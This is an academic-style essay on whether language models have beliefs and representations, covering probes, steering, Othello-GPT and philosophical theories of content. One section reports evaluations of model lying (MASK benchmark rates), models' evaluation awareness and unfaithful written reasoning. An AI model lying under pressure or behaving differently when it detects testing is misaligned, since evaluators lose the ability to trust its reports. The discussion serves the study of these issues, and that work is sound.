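# Beliefs and representations in language models: describing internal states without treating them as stored objects

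## What is inside a language model, and what it means to turn a process into a thing

A language model is a computer program that takes text and computes how probable every possible next piece of text is. The program chooses a piece, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again, and by repeating these steps it produces the answers, essays and code that people get from systems such as ChatGPT and Claude. People who build, test and write about these programs often describe them in words used for minds, saying that a model knows a fact, believes a claim or represents a city. Fortune (2025), for instance, reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, "often understands when it's being tested".

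Such sentences may describe something inside the program, summarise what the program tends to do, or offer a convenient way of talking about a long calculation. Philosophers argued over how to interpret similar sentences about human beliefs long before language models existed. Researchers who now measure the insides of models have inherited both the argument and its vocabulary.

### From text to numbers and back

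Before a model processes a text, software splits it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Each token has an identifying number, and the model first replaces that number with a vector, a long list of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, and each layer changes it in two steps. The first step, attention, mixes in information from earlier tokens. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) gives the example "The student chose the class because it was easy", in which attention lets the vector for "it" pick up information from "class". In the second step, a small network called a multilayer perceptron (MLP) transforms the vector at each position separately.

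*Thinking Outside the Box* (2026) puts the whole thing in two lines. Write $x_i^{(l)}$ for the vector at token position $i$ as it enters layer $l$. Then

$$\tilde{x}_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}\big(x_{1:i}^{(l)}\big)$$

$$x_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{x}_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}\big(\tilde{x}_i^{(l)}\big)$$

The plus signs mean that each step adds something to the vector it receives. After the last layer, the model turns the vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. Given "The capital of France is", a competent model puts most of the probability on "Paris".

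This computation involves two kinds of numbers, weights and activations, and much of the later argument depends on distinguishing them. The weights are the numbers inside the functions Attn and MLP, and in the steps at either end. Training adjusts them, example by example, until the model predicts the next token well. Developers then adjust them further using sample conversations and people's rankings of answers. After that, the weights normally stay fixed, whoever is using the model. The activations are the vectors $x$. The model computes them from the input text, so different texts produce different activations, and they are not a permanent part of the model. To save time during a conversation, the program usually keeps some intermediate results for earlier tokens and reuses them, a practice that *Curved Inference* (2025) describes under its usual name, key-value caching. These results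 are saved only for that conversation, and saving them doesn't change the weights.

When nobody is running a language model, it consists only of its weights. Anything it retains about Paris between conversations is in those weights, but a person who opened the file would find many numbers and no entry labeled "France".

One of several ways researchers study activations is to train a probe, a small classifier that predicts a label from them. To find out whether a model tracks grammatical number, they might run the model on many sentences like "The keys to the cabinet...", record the activations at one layer, and train a probe to tell plural subjects from singular ones. If the probe succeeds on new sentences, the activations carry information about the subject's number.

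Steering means changing a model's activations during a run and observing how the output changes. A related method deletes information instead of adding it. Millière and Buckner report that Lasri and colleagues used this method in 2022 and found that a model got worse at matching verbs to subjects after they removed information about grammatical number.

A feature is a unit researchers use to describe a model's insides, often a direction in the space of activations that is associated with some property of the text. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) points out that the word sometimes refers to the direction inside the model and sometimes to the property outside it, such as positive sentiment or the Golden Gate Bridge. Philosophers call the internal state the vehicle and what it is about the content. The distinction matters in practice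 because methods that list features, such as sparse autoencoders, produce candidate vehicles, and researchers still have to establish their content.

### Reification

To reify is to treat an abstraction, a pattern or a process as if it were a separate thing with causal powers. Football commentators often do this with team spirit. A team has good spirit when its players cover for each other, keep running when they are two goals down and don't sulk. "Spirit" is a useful summary of this behavior, and a coach could use it to predict how the next match will go. But it is a mistake to explain the behavior by the spirit, as if spirit were something separate that made the players act this way.

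Treating a process as a thing is sometimes justified. Biologists spoke of genes for decades on the evidence of inheritance alone, and genes turned out to have a physical basis that chemists could isolate. Researchers have to find out case by case whether a noun first used as a summary also names a thing.

We can easily come to treat a language model's pattern of answering as an object with a location, without doing any experiment, because each step in the reasoning seems small. The model answers "Paris", so we say it has a belief about Paris. We then assume that the belief must be somewhere, and that a good enough instrument should be able to find it, read it and perhaps edit it.

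### What "the model believes that Paris is the capital of France" could mean

The most literal reading of "the model believes that Paris is the capital of France" is that the model contains a stored item with that content, which persists between uses. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2025) observes that he believes Paris is the capital of France even when he is asleep. He calls such an inactive belief dispositional and a currently active judgment occurrent. He suggests that in a neural network, weights would encode dispositional beliefs and activations would encode occurrent judgments. This gives researchers a rough idea of where to look, but leaves open whether the weights store each belief as a separate item.

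On a second reading, the sentence describes only conduct. The model is disposed to answer "Paris" to the question in its many phrasings, and to behave accordingly elsewhere. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), a test of honesty in models, explains belief with this example. A model that believes Paris is the capital of France will also send a traveller there when asked for directions from the south of France to the capital. The paper describes this as the "consistent internalization of facts", which sounds like storage, but it measures whether the model's answers agree with each other.

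Other readings concern what happens during a run. The sentence might mean that, while the model processes a text about France, a probe could decode "Paris" from its activations, or decode that the claim is true (some researchers look for a single direction that separates true statements from false ones in general). A stronger reading is that the decodable state *causes* the answer. A researcher who altered the state in the right way should then be able to make the model name another city and also direct the traveller to that city.

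Finally, the sentence may be an observer's interpretation. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025), Smith, Chughtai and Nanda of Google DeepMind describe a programmer who says that Gemini, Google's model, is confused because it "thinks" he is using one software tool when he is using another. The remark helps him decide what to put in the next prompt, and he need not mean anything more by it. The researchers themselves go further and hold that a system has a belief to the extent that treating it as having that belief predicts what it does.

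A speaker can accept one of these readings and reject another without contradiction. Suppose an engineer recorded a model's replies to an enormous number of questions and saved them in a lookup table. Smith and colleagues discuss such a table, which is similar to the "Blockhead" machine that the philosopher Ned Block imagined in 1981. The table would return "Paris" for the capital of France as reliably as the model did, so it does well on the conduct reading, at least for the questions it covers. But a classifier trained on some of its entries would find no pattern that applies to the rest. Conversely, a probe may decode a fact from a model's activations even if those activations play no part in producing the answer.

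### Three things "represents" can mean

"Represents" has ambiguities of its own, though people often choose it over "believes" because it sounds more technical and so safer. In *Use and usability* (2026), Baker, Lange and five colleagues, who come from philosophy, neuroscience and computer science, concede that they may not share a single concept of representation. They sort the existing concepts into three levels, according to whether a state carries information, is usable, or is used.

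On the most permissive concept of representation, a state represents anything it carries information about, meaning anything it varies with in a non-accidental way. A person's heart rate represents their excitement, and any layer of a neural network represents the input, since its activations depend on the input. With this concept, engineers can compare encodings and ask which ones are compact or well organised without first settling what a representation really is. The concept also has drawbacks. It implies that green leaves represent past sunshine, and that a cell in the visual cortex that responds to edges represents an edge in the image, the boundary of an object and a scrap of texture all at once. It also fits badly with states that concern things not present, as in imagination, because there may be nothing in the world for them to vary with.

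The most serious problem is that nothing at this level can misrepresent, because a correlation can be weak but not false. Baker and colleagues give the example of someone wearing prism glasses that flip the image entering the eyes. This person reaches left for an object that is on the right, and the natural explanation is that their visual system misrepresents where things are. The information view can't explain the error this way, because flipping an image loses no information, so the states of that visual system carry as much information about the object as anyone else's. The same problem arises when people see a face in an electrical outlet. If a brain state occurs for both faces and certain outlets, then on the information view it correctly represents "face or face-like outlet", and nobody has made a mistake.

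The next concept adds usability. The information must be relevant to a task the system performs, or be in a format that a later process could use, or both. The retina's output contains enough information to identify an object, but extracting the identity takes much more processing. An encrypted file represents its text only for someone with the key. In neural networks, the standard test is a linear probe, which compares a weighted sum of the activations with a threshold. Researchers assume that the next layer could do something equally simple. This concept also makes error possible, because once a researcher supposes that the state serves the task of spotting other people, its response to the outlet counts as a failure at that task.

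That gain depends on assumptions, however. The researcher chooses the task and the type of decoder, and different choices could lead to a different conclusion about what the state represents. More important for language models, a successful probe shows only how a model *could* produce its behaviour. The state it decodes may have no effect on what the model does.

Only the concept of a used representation closes that gap, because it requires the state to have an effect downstream. Part of the evidence that one area of a monkey's brain represents motion is that interfering with the area changes the monkey's judgments about which way a field of dots is moving. For a language model, the equivalent is to intervene on the activations and get a predictable change in the output. This lets researchers trace a particular error to a particular state, but it often doesn't establish exactly what the state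 represents. Physiologists have known for decades that part of the frog's brain responds to small dark moving spots and drives the lunge at prey, and they still disagree about whether the state represents food or just small moving objects. The requirement also excludes states that will matter only after further learning. Baker and colleagues give the example of a phrase that someone has memorised by sound in a language they do not yet speak.

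If the input mentions the capital of France, it is close to trivial that a model's activations carry information about it. Showing that a linear probe can read the capital from those activations is a finding, and showing that editing them redirects the traveller would be a stronger one. A paper could describe any of the three with the sentence "the model represents that Paris is the capital of France". At a neuroscience conference in 2024, the *Use and usability* team informally polled visitors to their poster, asking at which level they thought about representation and at which level they published. Some thought at a more demanding level than they published, and nobody reported the reverse. I read this as a tendency to watch for in work on language models too, where a word can suggest that information is "used" when the experiment supports only "usable".

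The authors think their sorting of representations into levels makes the question of whether representations "really exist" much less pressing. Whether a system has the structure that a given claim attributes to it is still a question with an answer. The authors also find it plausible that a system could have representations at all of these levels and still have no beliefs.

### The disjunction problem

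Machine-learning engineers generally use "representation" for any internal encoding of data that a model can operate on. Philosophers usually also require an internal state to have a definite content, to be capable of misrepresenting things, and to play a suitable part in the system. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, accept the engineers' usage but object when evidence for representations in that sense is used to draw conclusions about representations in the philosophers' sense.

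Their main example is a puzzle that the philosopher Jerry Fodor set out in 1987. Suppose a certain pattern of brain activity occurs when a person sees a dog, and also when the person mistakes a horse for a dog on a dark evening. If a state means whatever causes it, the pattern must mean *dog, or horse in poor light*, and the person was right about the horse. Fodor called this the disjunction problem, after the logician's term for an "or" statement. Even when the person does see a dog, the dog is not the only regular cause of the pattern, because the light reflected from the dog and the image on the retina also cause it.

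Much the same puzzle arises for a language model. Suppose activation along some direction is strong whenever the text concerns the capital of France. It may be nearly as strong for texts about the seat of the French government, for any passage where the word "Paris" is likely to come next, and occasionally for a story set in Paris, Texas. Correlation alone doesn't determine whether that last case is an error.

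Landau and Keren use the argument against the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. According to that hypothesis, the internal encodings of different models grow more alike as the models improve because they are all approaching the structure of one underlying reality. Researchers gather geometrical evidence for this by giving two models the same inputs, recording which inputs each model encodes as similar, and measuring how well the two patterns match. Landau and Keren reply that a match shows that two systems organise information alike but does not determine what either system's states are about. The evidence also has a statistical problem, because Gröger and colleagues proved in 2026 that chance correlations increase as models get larger. When they corrected for this, many of the reported similarities disappeared, though some local ones survived.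 The evidence seems to me to support only the weaker conclusion that models trained on a lot of data develop some similar and useful structures.

The usual answer to Fodor's puzzle appeals to function. If evolution or learning shaped the pattern to respond to dogs, then it means *dog*, and its response to a horse at dusk is a malfunction. These theories, called teleosemantics, originally relied on biological evolution, which language models did not undergo. Landau and Keren therefore favour the philosopher Nicholas Shea's version, in which learning and a record of successful use can also supply the function.

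Given a theory of a state's function, researchers can test whether an error is a misrepresentation. Millière and Buckner describe such a test for a model that writes a plural verb after a singular subject. The researcher checks whether a probe decodes "plural" from the activations at that moment, then changes only that part of the activations to "singular". If the model then writes the correct verb, the original mistake was plausibly a misrepresentation. Without the theory of function, the same experiment would show only that the state helps to cause the verb.

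### Why the wording matters

Some of the most consequential tests of AI systems are defined in terms of belief. Williams and colleagues summarise the standard philosophical account, on which lying is asserting something one does not believe and deceiving is causing a false belief on purpose. On this account, a system without beliefs can produce true or false output but cannot lie or deceive. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, note that evaluators presuppose beliefs whenever they define and measure deception. Audits presuppose knowledge in a similar way. Apollo Research's *Claude Sonnet 3.7 (often) knows when it’s in alignment evaluations* uses the term "evaluation awareness" for a model's noticing that it is being tested, and warns that this lowers the trust evaluators can place in their results. Anthropic (2026) reports investigating evaluation awareness,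 among other matters, before releasing Claude Opus 4.6.

The result of a lying evaluation depends on how the evaluator defines "belief". In the MASK benchmark, evaluators ask a model about a fact three times in neutral terms, and add two indirect questions when the answer is yes or no. They treat the answers as the model's belief if they agree, and record "no belief" otherwise. They then use another prompt to pressure the model to state something false, and count a statement that contradicts the belief as a lie. By this measure, Ren and colleagues found that Grok 2 lied in 63% of cases and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in about 27%. According to Smith and colleagues, xAI uses the benchmark in its risk management framework.

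They doubt that all of these are lies. In one MASK prompt, the model plays a Secret Service agent guarding classified documents in a facility under the White House, and the President asks about a breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave false assurances, but it also included stage directions about its rigid posture and professional calm, as if writing a scene in a novel. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) avoids the question of sincerity by defining a model's "default belief" as whatever the ordinary assistant persona consistently states when it has no incentive to lie, and counting any contradiction of that belief as a lie, even in role-play. This definition gives researchers clear labels for their experiments, but it differs from the standard account, on which an actor reciting false lines is not lying.

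In another experiment, Smith and colleagues told Gemini in its instructions that it was Qwen, a different company's model. Under ordinary questioning, Gemini kept saying it was Qwen and was hard to talk out of it. After the MASK prompts, by contrast, simply inviting the model to stop role-playing almost always brought back its usual identity. Smith and colleagues conclude that the Qwen instruction probably changed what the model believed about itself. If so, "I am Qwen" is an honest mistake, but an evaluator who measured the model's belief in a separate conversation without that instruction would have recorded it as a lie.

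## The view that beliefs are internal states that can be found

Whether Gemini lied or made an honest mistake when it called itself Qwen depends on what it believed at the time. A natural way to check is to look inside the model, and representationalism explains why that might work. On this view, to believe something is to have an internal state with that content and the right causal role. A model's answers are evidence of its beliefs, as a fever is evidence of an infection, and researchers can hope to find the beliefs themselves.

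Jerry Fodor, who set out the disjunction problem, was also a leading defender of this view. Suppose a woman sees rain and picks up an umbrella. On Fodor's account, one of her internal states represents that it is raining, another represents staying dry as a goal, and together they cause her to pick it up. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) describe two requirements Fodor set for such states in 1975. The states must have causal powers, so a state that merely accompanies the behaviour doesn't count. Their effects must also fit their content. For example, a state that means "it is raining" should combine with one that means "if it rains, the match is off" to produce a third that means "the match is off". Fodor thought this required states built from reusable parts, as sentences are built from words, and he called the system a language of thought.

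He also proposed an answer to his own puzzle about the dog and the horse. A horse at dusk sets off the dog state only because dogs do, but dogs would set it off even if horses didn't. The state therefore means *dog*, and its response to the horse is an error.

### A model that learned Othello from lists of moves

Much of the case for finding such states in language models rests on a small model trained on the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 board. Each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs between itself and one of the player's other discs, and the trapped discs change colour. One move can change several squares, so a list of moves doesn't directly show who holds which square.

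In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer language model on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves, written only as sequences of squares. They gave it no rules and no board. The trained model, Othello-GPT, ranked an illegal move first in 0.01% of cases, compared with 93.29% before training. To test whether it had memorised games, they picked one of the four possible opening moves and trained another copy without any game that began with it. That copy's error rate was still only 0.02%.

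They then trained probes to read from the activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes had error rates above 20%, not much better than the roughly 27% they got on an untrained network. Nonlinear probes, which are small neural networks themselves, reduced the error to 1.7%. But *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises the possibility that the more powerful probe, rather than the model, computed the board. The probe could have done this if it recovered the list of moves from the activations and had learned the rules during its own training. The same nonlinear probes still had an error rate of about 25% on an untrained network, which makes this explanation less likely. It doesn't rule it out, since training the model might only have put the move list into a form that was easier for the probe to use.

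The interventions are stronger evidence. Li and colleagues adjusted the activations at a middle layer and every later layer, in small steps, until the probe's output indicated that one disc had changed colour. They then compared the model's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting both illegal moves included and legal moves left out as errors. The predictions averaged 2.68 errors without the edit and 0.12 with it. The method worked equally well for positions that no legal game could reach, where errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. Memorised sequences can't easily explain that result, because no legal sequence leads to those positions. In Baker and colleagues' terms, the board representation is *used* as well as decodable.

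A year later, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, probed the same model with different labels. They labelled each disc by whether it belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), rather than by whether it was black or white. The accuracy of linear probes rose from about 75% to 99.6%. Linear probes had done worse with the colour labels because getting from "mine" to "black" requires taking account of whose turn it is and reversing the answer on every other move, which a weighted sum can't do. The nonlinear probes could do this, so part of their advantage had apparently come from converting the model's scheme into the researchers' one.

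The new labels also made steering much simpler. Nanda and colleagues could flip a disc by adding a single vector at each layer, which reduced the errors from 2.72 to 0.10. They took the episode as a warning against "projecting our preconceptions". This warning is especially useful for representationalists, because someone who had tried only linear probes with the labels "black" and "white" would have wrongly concluded that the model had no simple representation of the board.

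If the model works out the board and then uses it to choose moves, the correct board should appear at an earlier layer than the correct moves. But Nanda and colleagues found that this order was often reversed from about the middle of the game onwards. Edits to the board still changed the predictions late in the game, so the model was still using it, but it probably had other ways to find legal moves too. When most squares are full, nearly every empty one may be legal, and a simpler rule will often work. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) still summarises the research as showing a two-step procedure, in which the model updates the board and then predicts from it, though this fits the first half of a game better than the second.

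*MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026) tested how abstract the board representation is by training single models on two games at once. The games included a variant of Othello that flips only the outermost trapped discs and another that removes trapped discs from the board. A probe trained on one game could steer the model's play in the other almost as well as that game's own probe, so the models did not keep a separate board for each game. In another experiment, the two games had identical rules, but the names of the squares were scrambled in one of them. The directions for the two boards had a cosine similarity of 0.03 (where 1 means the same direction). After a rotation the similarity was 0.98, compared with 0.68 for randomly shuffled directions, so the model had learned the same arrangement twice, regardless of what the squares were called.

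Another result is less favourable. If a model represents the board, two sequences of moves that lead to the same position should lead to the same predictions. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, report that Vafa and colleagues tested this on a version of Othello-GPT trained on human championship games. The model accepted a move after one opening and rejected it after another that led to the same board. When Vafa and colleagues replaced even a small fraction of its moves with other legal ones, it produced mostly invalid games. The version trained on random games did not have this problem. The championship version had seen far fewer games, about 140,000 before Li and colleagues set some aside for testing, and even the best nonlinear probe that Li and colleagues measured misread 9.4% of its squares. So a probe can decode most of a board from a model whose predictions of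 legal moves do not consistently depend on the board alone.

### Testing models against theories of representation

Othello-GPT is the main worked example in Goldstein and Levinstein's survey, which takes the leading philosophical theories of representation one at a time and asks whether language models satisfy them. Informational theories start from the permissive idea of carrying information, for which the philosopher Fred Dretske set a high standard in 1981. In suitable background conditions, a state $s$ carries the information that $p$ only if

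$$P(p \mid s) = 1$$

Some philosophers require that the state guarantee $p$, and a probe with an error rate of 1.7% falls just short of that standard. Others require only that the state make $p$ more likely, and the Othello activations easily meet that standard, as do those of nearly any network. The causal condition is harder to meet, and Goldstein and Levinstein rely on the interventions as evidence that it is met.

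Under structural theories, the relations among internal states must mirror the relations among the things represented, as distances on a map mirror distances on the ground. Patel and Pavlick tested this in 2022 with GPT-3, an OpenAI model trained only on text. They showed it grids of zeros containing a single 1, with a few examples of how to name the position. After examples that used only north and east, the model also answered correctly for south and west, and it adapted when the researchers rotated the whole grid. This suggests that its concepts of direction form a connected system. However, the evidence comes from the model's answers, so it supports a claim about internal structure only indirectly. Gurnee and Tegmark later found that linear probes could recover the locations of places and the dates of events from the internal states of Meta's Llama 2 models. Like Landau and Keren, Goldstein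 and Levinstein accept that structure alone doesn't determine what a state is about.

Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training can play the role of natural selection in the teleosemantic condition, because it keeps the weights that reduce prediction error. They see no reason why it should matter for content that mutations are random and training adjustments aren't. They also argue that tracking the world can be a state's function even if training selects only for predicting text, because tracking the world can help a model predict text. For example, a model continuing a physics textbook will do better if it has picked up some physics.

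They are more cautious about whether language models meet Fodor's condition that internal states interact as reasoning requires. They doubt that learning rules like Othello's, which resemble a grammar in permitting some sequences and forbidding others, is enough to show that a language model represents how physical things behave. For that, they turn to other evidence, including an experiment in which GPT-4 judged whether an improvised object counted as a mop. Its judgments depended on the object's design, purpose and use in roughly the way that people's do.

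Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that language models have robust internal representations, but that whether they have beliefs is still open. Representation isn't enough for belief, because beliefs guide action together with desires. Someone who believes the shop is shut stays at home if she wants milk, but might set out if she wants to burgle it. A system with beliefs therefore needs stable dispositions to act. A small change in the wording of a question can produce very different behaviour in a model, and Goldstein and Levinstein regard this instability as perhaps the most serious threat to the claim that models have such dispositions.

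They offer two replies to the problem that a model's answers differ between conversations, but don't fully commit to either. Each conversation might involve a separate agent with its own beliefs and goals, so these differences would be no more puzzling than differences between people. Or the model might have one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and say different things to different people in pursuit of it. The problem with the second reply is that it treats inconsistent answers as evidence of lying. An interpreter who can explain away any inconsistency like this needs some independent way to find out what the model believes.

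Goldstein and Levinstein expect questions about belief in language models to be easier for representationalists than for philosophers who define belief by behaviour. Researchers know much less about how models behave than about how people behave, but they can inspect every number inside a model.

### Four criteria for a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) point out in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* that the usual ways of measuring human belief don't transfer well to language models. An economist can find out which of two events someone thinks is more likely by offering a choice between a dollar if the first happens and a dollar if the second does. A model can't collect the dollar and may not want it. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore propose looking for an internal state that tags a sentence as true or false and that the model uses, with other information, to produce its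 output. They give four criteria for such a state, each of which can be met to varying degrees.

**Accuracy** requires the state to be right most of the time about matters on which the model should have true beliefs. We attribute beliefs to a model partly to explain why it does so well, and mostly false beliefs wouldn't explain that. **Coherence** requires the state to respect logic and meaning. If it marks "Paris is in France" as true, it should mark "Paris is not in France" as false, and it should mark "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup" the same way. It should also extend to combinations, such as two claims joined with "and".

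A state can pass the test of accuracy and fail the test of coherence, or the reverse. In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained probes that separated true statements from false ones with high accuracy, but their data contained no negations. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences like "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, so what the probes had found wasn't coherent. Conversely, a state that tracked what is true in the Sherlock Holmes stories could be coherent, since a story can be consistent, but it would be wrong about the real world.

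More data doesn't fully solve the problem. Researchers can train probes and test their accuracy only on settled facts, which share properties besides truth, such as being easy to verify online and accepted by most Westerners. A probe that has learned one of those properties will look like a truth probe until someone applies it to a disputed claim, which is where a truth probe would be most useful. Researchers can test a probe for coherence without knowing the answers. For example, the number of stars in the Milky Way must be odd or even, so the probe should mark exactly one of those claims as true. But too many other properties also pass this test for it to single out truth.

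**Uniformity** means that the same method of decoding works across subjects, from the locations of cities to the sizes of numbers. Without it, a researcher couldn't use a probe trained on known facts to find out what a model believes about anything else. Herrmann and Levinstein call this a pragmatic requirement and mention weak evidence that current models don't meet a strong version of it. A model might track truth using different codes for different subjects. They say such a model would have beliefs in some sense, but no single belief-like representation.

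The last criterion is **use**, which requires the state to affect the output as a belief should. In their example, someone is about to go out in the rain and can take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. The model recommends the umbrella. Researchers then push the activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood. If the model now recommends the newspaper, which gives some cover, the state meets the criterion.

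Use is also the hardest criterion to test, because what a system does with a belief depends on its goals too. An honest model and a deceptive one would both benefit from true beliefs but would use them in opposite ways. Researchers know what Othello-GPT should do when a disc changes colour, because the game's rules determine which moves are legal. There are no comparable rules for what a general-purpose model should do when one of its beliefs changes.

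### Thought logging

Chalmers sets a more ambitious goal, propositional interpretability, which means explaining an AI system in terms of its propositional attitudes. These are states, such as beliefs and desires, that are directed at a claim that can be true or false. His central challenge is to build a "thought logging" system that takes the computational facts about a model, plus facts about its environment where these matter, and records the model's attitudes over time. A log for a chess program might record the goal of winning, a judgment with 80% confidence that moving the queen to f8 will win, the goal of making that move, and then the move.

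The idea has a precedent in a 1974 thought experiment by the philosopher David Lewis. He imagined knowing every physical fact about a man called Karl and having to work out from these what Karl believes, wants and means. Lewis accepted that nobody could do this in practice, since nobody has all the physical facts about a person. Researchers do, however, have nearly all the computational facts about a language model.

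A log of active concepts would be much less useful, though it is closer to what existing methods provide. If a log shows that *kill* and *humans* are both active, the model might be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Even a log of whole propositions would leave out the system's attitude to each one. A system that represents that members of some group are often refused loans might believe this, suppose it for the sake of argument or have it as a goal. Chalmers points out that these attitudes would lead to very different behaviour.

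Chalmers finds obstacles in every current method. Probes need labelled examples, so researchers can look only for propositions they have already thought of, and only where they know the truth. Probes also suit beliefs better than goals. Sparse autoencoders produce open-ended lists, but mostly of concepts, and it is unclear how to tell which concepts belong together in a proposition. Feng and colleagues made some progress on this in 2024. They decoded names and countries separately from a model's activations, then used another probe to match them, recovering propositions such as that Greg lives in Italy, but only for a small set of relations chosen in advance. Models can also write out their reasoning in sentences, which would already be a thought log if it were reliable. Chalmers cites evidence that such text often misstates the real reasons for an answer, and he expects it to leave a lot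 out.

Other obstacles would remain even with perfect instruments. A system that believes $p$ arguably also believes "$p$ or $q$" for every $q$, so a complete log would be infinite, and someone would have to decide which entries matter. On many theories, content also depends on a system's surroundings, so a state is about water only if it has the right connection to actual water. If so, inspecting the activations alone would not settle what the state means. There is also no complete theory of which physical or computational facts make a state a belief with a particular content. Chalmers thinks partial theories may be enough for partial logs, and expects the whole project to take decades.

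### Does this view have to reify?

When a log lists one belief per line, it is easy to imagine that the model contains one object for each line. The literature on Othello-GPT encourages a similar picture. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) compares the discovery of a board representation inside the model to finding a grid of two sorts of seeds, laid out to match the game you are playing, beside whatever has been calling out the moves. The comparison shows why the result is striking, but it also suggests that the model's internal states are like seeds, which stay in place between moves and can be picked up.

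Othello-GPT represents the board as a set of directions in a list of 512 numbers, not as a stored object. The directions for different squares share the same numbers, and the model builds the board up over several layers at each new move. Steering the represented board reliably requires changing the activations at many layers. Representationalists can accept all of this, since their view requires a state with content and effects but sets no requirement for how compact the state is or how long it lasts. Chalmers explicitly denies that propositional interpretability needs a language of thought. He argues that a network could have beliefs even if nothing in its design corresponds to them one by one.

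A belief also does not have to be all or nothing. A representation can meet Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria to a greater or lesser degree, and they would count it as uniform even if it appeared at different layers for simple and complicated sentences, provided researchers had a method that could track it across those layers. When a model's verdict changes with the prompt, Chalmers suggests applying the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's idea of "in-between believing", which describes people who neither fully believe something nor fully lack the belief.

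A model's beliefs may also be brief. The philosopher Grace Helton has argued that a state is a belief only if its owner can revise it in the face of strong evidence. This seems to count against beliefs in models, whose weights stay fixed during use. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that a model can still revise its activations as new evidence arrives within a conversation. They allow that, on Helton's principle, this might leave a model with active judgments but no standing beliefs, because the representations in its weights would guide its answers without being able to respond to evidence. On that reading, a model that isn't running doesn't believe that Paris is the capital of France, but it will when the subject comes up in a conversation.

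The view that beliefs are internal states doesn't require treating them as stored objects. A belief may be spread over many layers, present to some degree, and different in every conversation. But allowing for this makes the view harder to test, because a failed search is then only weak evidence against it. Othello-GPT supports the view because the claim was specific. Researchers said which directions represented which squares, predicted what would happen if they changed them, and were right. A representationalist who accepts a looser account of belief still has to say which state to change and what the model should then do differently.

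## The view that belief is a pattern in what a system does

Other philosophers think that what a system believes depends on how it acts, and would act, across many situations, and that a belief need not be any particular state inside the system. This view has two closely related versions. Interpretationists hold that a system has whatever beliefs best predict and make sense of its behaviour. Dispositionalists hold that to believe something is to be disposed to act and respond in ways that fit it.

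Daniel Dennett, the best-known interpretationist, recounts a conversation in which the designer of a chess program complained that a rival program "thinks it should get its queen out early". The remark was useful because an opponent could usually count on chasing that queen around the board. The rival program contained many explicit representations, but none of them meant anything like "get the queen out early". The early queen moves resulted from its general procedure for choosing moves.

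Dennett used the chess example against Fodor, who replied in 1987 that a system's rules of operation need not be written down inside it, although the contents of its thoughts must be. That reply handles the example fairly well, since bringing the queen out early looks like a rule of play. The two sides still disagree about a language model's belief that Paris is the capital of France, which looks much more like the content of a thought.

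### The intentional stance

Dennett distinguished three ways of predicting what something will do. From the physical stance, an observer uses the laws of physics and the object's material state. From the design stance, the observer assumes that the object will do what its makers meant it to do, which is how most people predict an alarm clock. From the intentional stance, the observer treats the object as a rational agent. The observer works out what it ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, given its purpose, then predicts that it will do whatever would best satisfy those desires if those beliefs were true. People who play against a chess computer often take this stance. They can't follow the currents in the chips and probably haven't read the program, but they can look for the computer's best move and expect it to play that.

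In 1981 Dennett concluded that any system whose behaviour this strategy predicts well is a believer "in the fullest sense of the word" (quoted in Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's *AI Wellbeing*, 2025). This standard risks counting nearly everything as a believer. Dennett himself pointed out that one could credit a lectern with the belief that it is at the centre of the civilised world and the desire to stay there, although we can predict that it will stay put without attributing beliefs to it. As Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini explain, interpretationists such as Dennett therefore add that attributing beliefs to a system must explain it better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact does.

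Donald Davidson, the other main source of the view, also restricted the evidence: his interpreter knows only how a person behaves. Chalmers contrasts him with Lewis, whose imagined interpreter knew every physical fact about the person. Davidson held that what a fully informed interpreter could learn about someone's beliefs is all there is to learn about them.

### When a pattern is real

Dennett argued in "Real Patterns" (1991) that some patterns exist whether or not anyone notices them, so beliefs need not be convenient fictions even if they are whatever makes prediction easy. Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, state his criterion as the claim that a pattern exists in data if and only if some description of the data is more efficient than the "bit map", the complete list of every element.

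A favourite illustration is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each on or off. A simple rule determines each cell's next state from its current state and how many of its neighbours are on. A glider is an arrangement of five "on" cells that reappears every four steps, one square further along a diagonal. The cells stay in place and only switch on and off, and the rule doesn't mention gliders, but an observer who sees a glider heading across an empty part of the grid can predict which cells will be on hundreds of steps later without calculating the steps between. Thinking of the glider as an extra object that switches the cells on and off would be reification, but it is still true that there is a glider on the grid.

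A small calculation shows how the criterion could apply to belief. Suppose a model answers $N$ yes-or-no questions, with no regularity except whatever its supposed beliefs account for. Writing the answers out takes $N$ bits. If an attribution of beliefs predicts a fraction $q$ of them correctly, a record of where it goes wrong takes about

$$N\,H(q), \qquad H(q) = -q\log_2 q - (1-q)\log_2(1-q)$$

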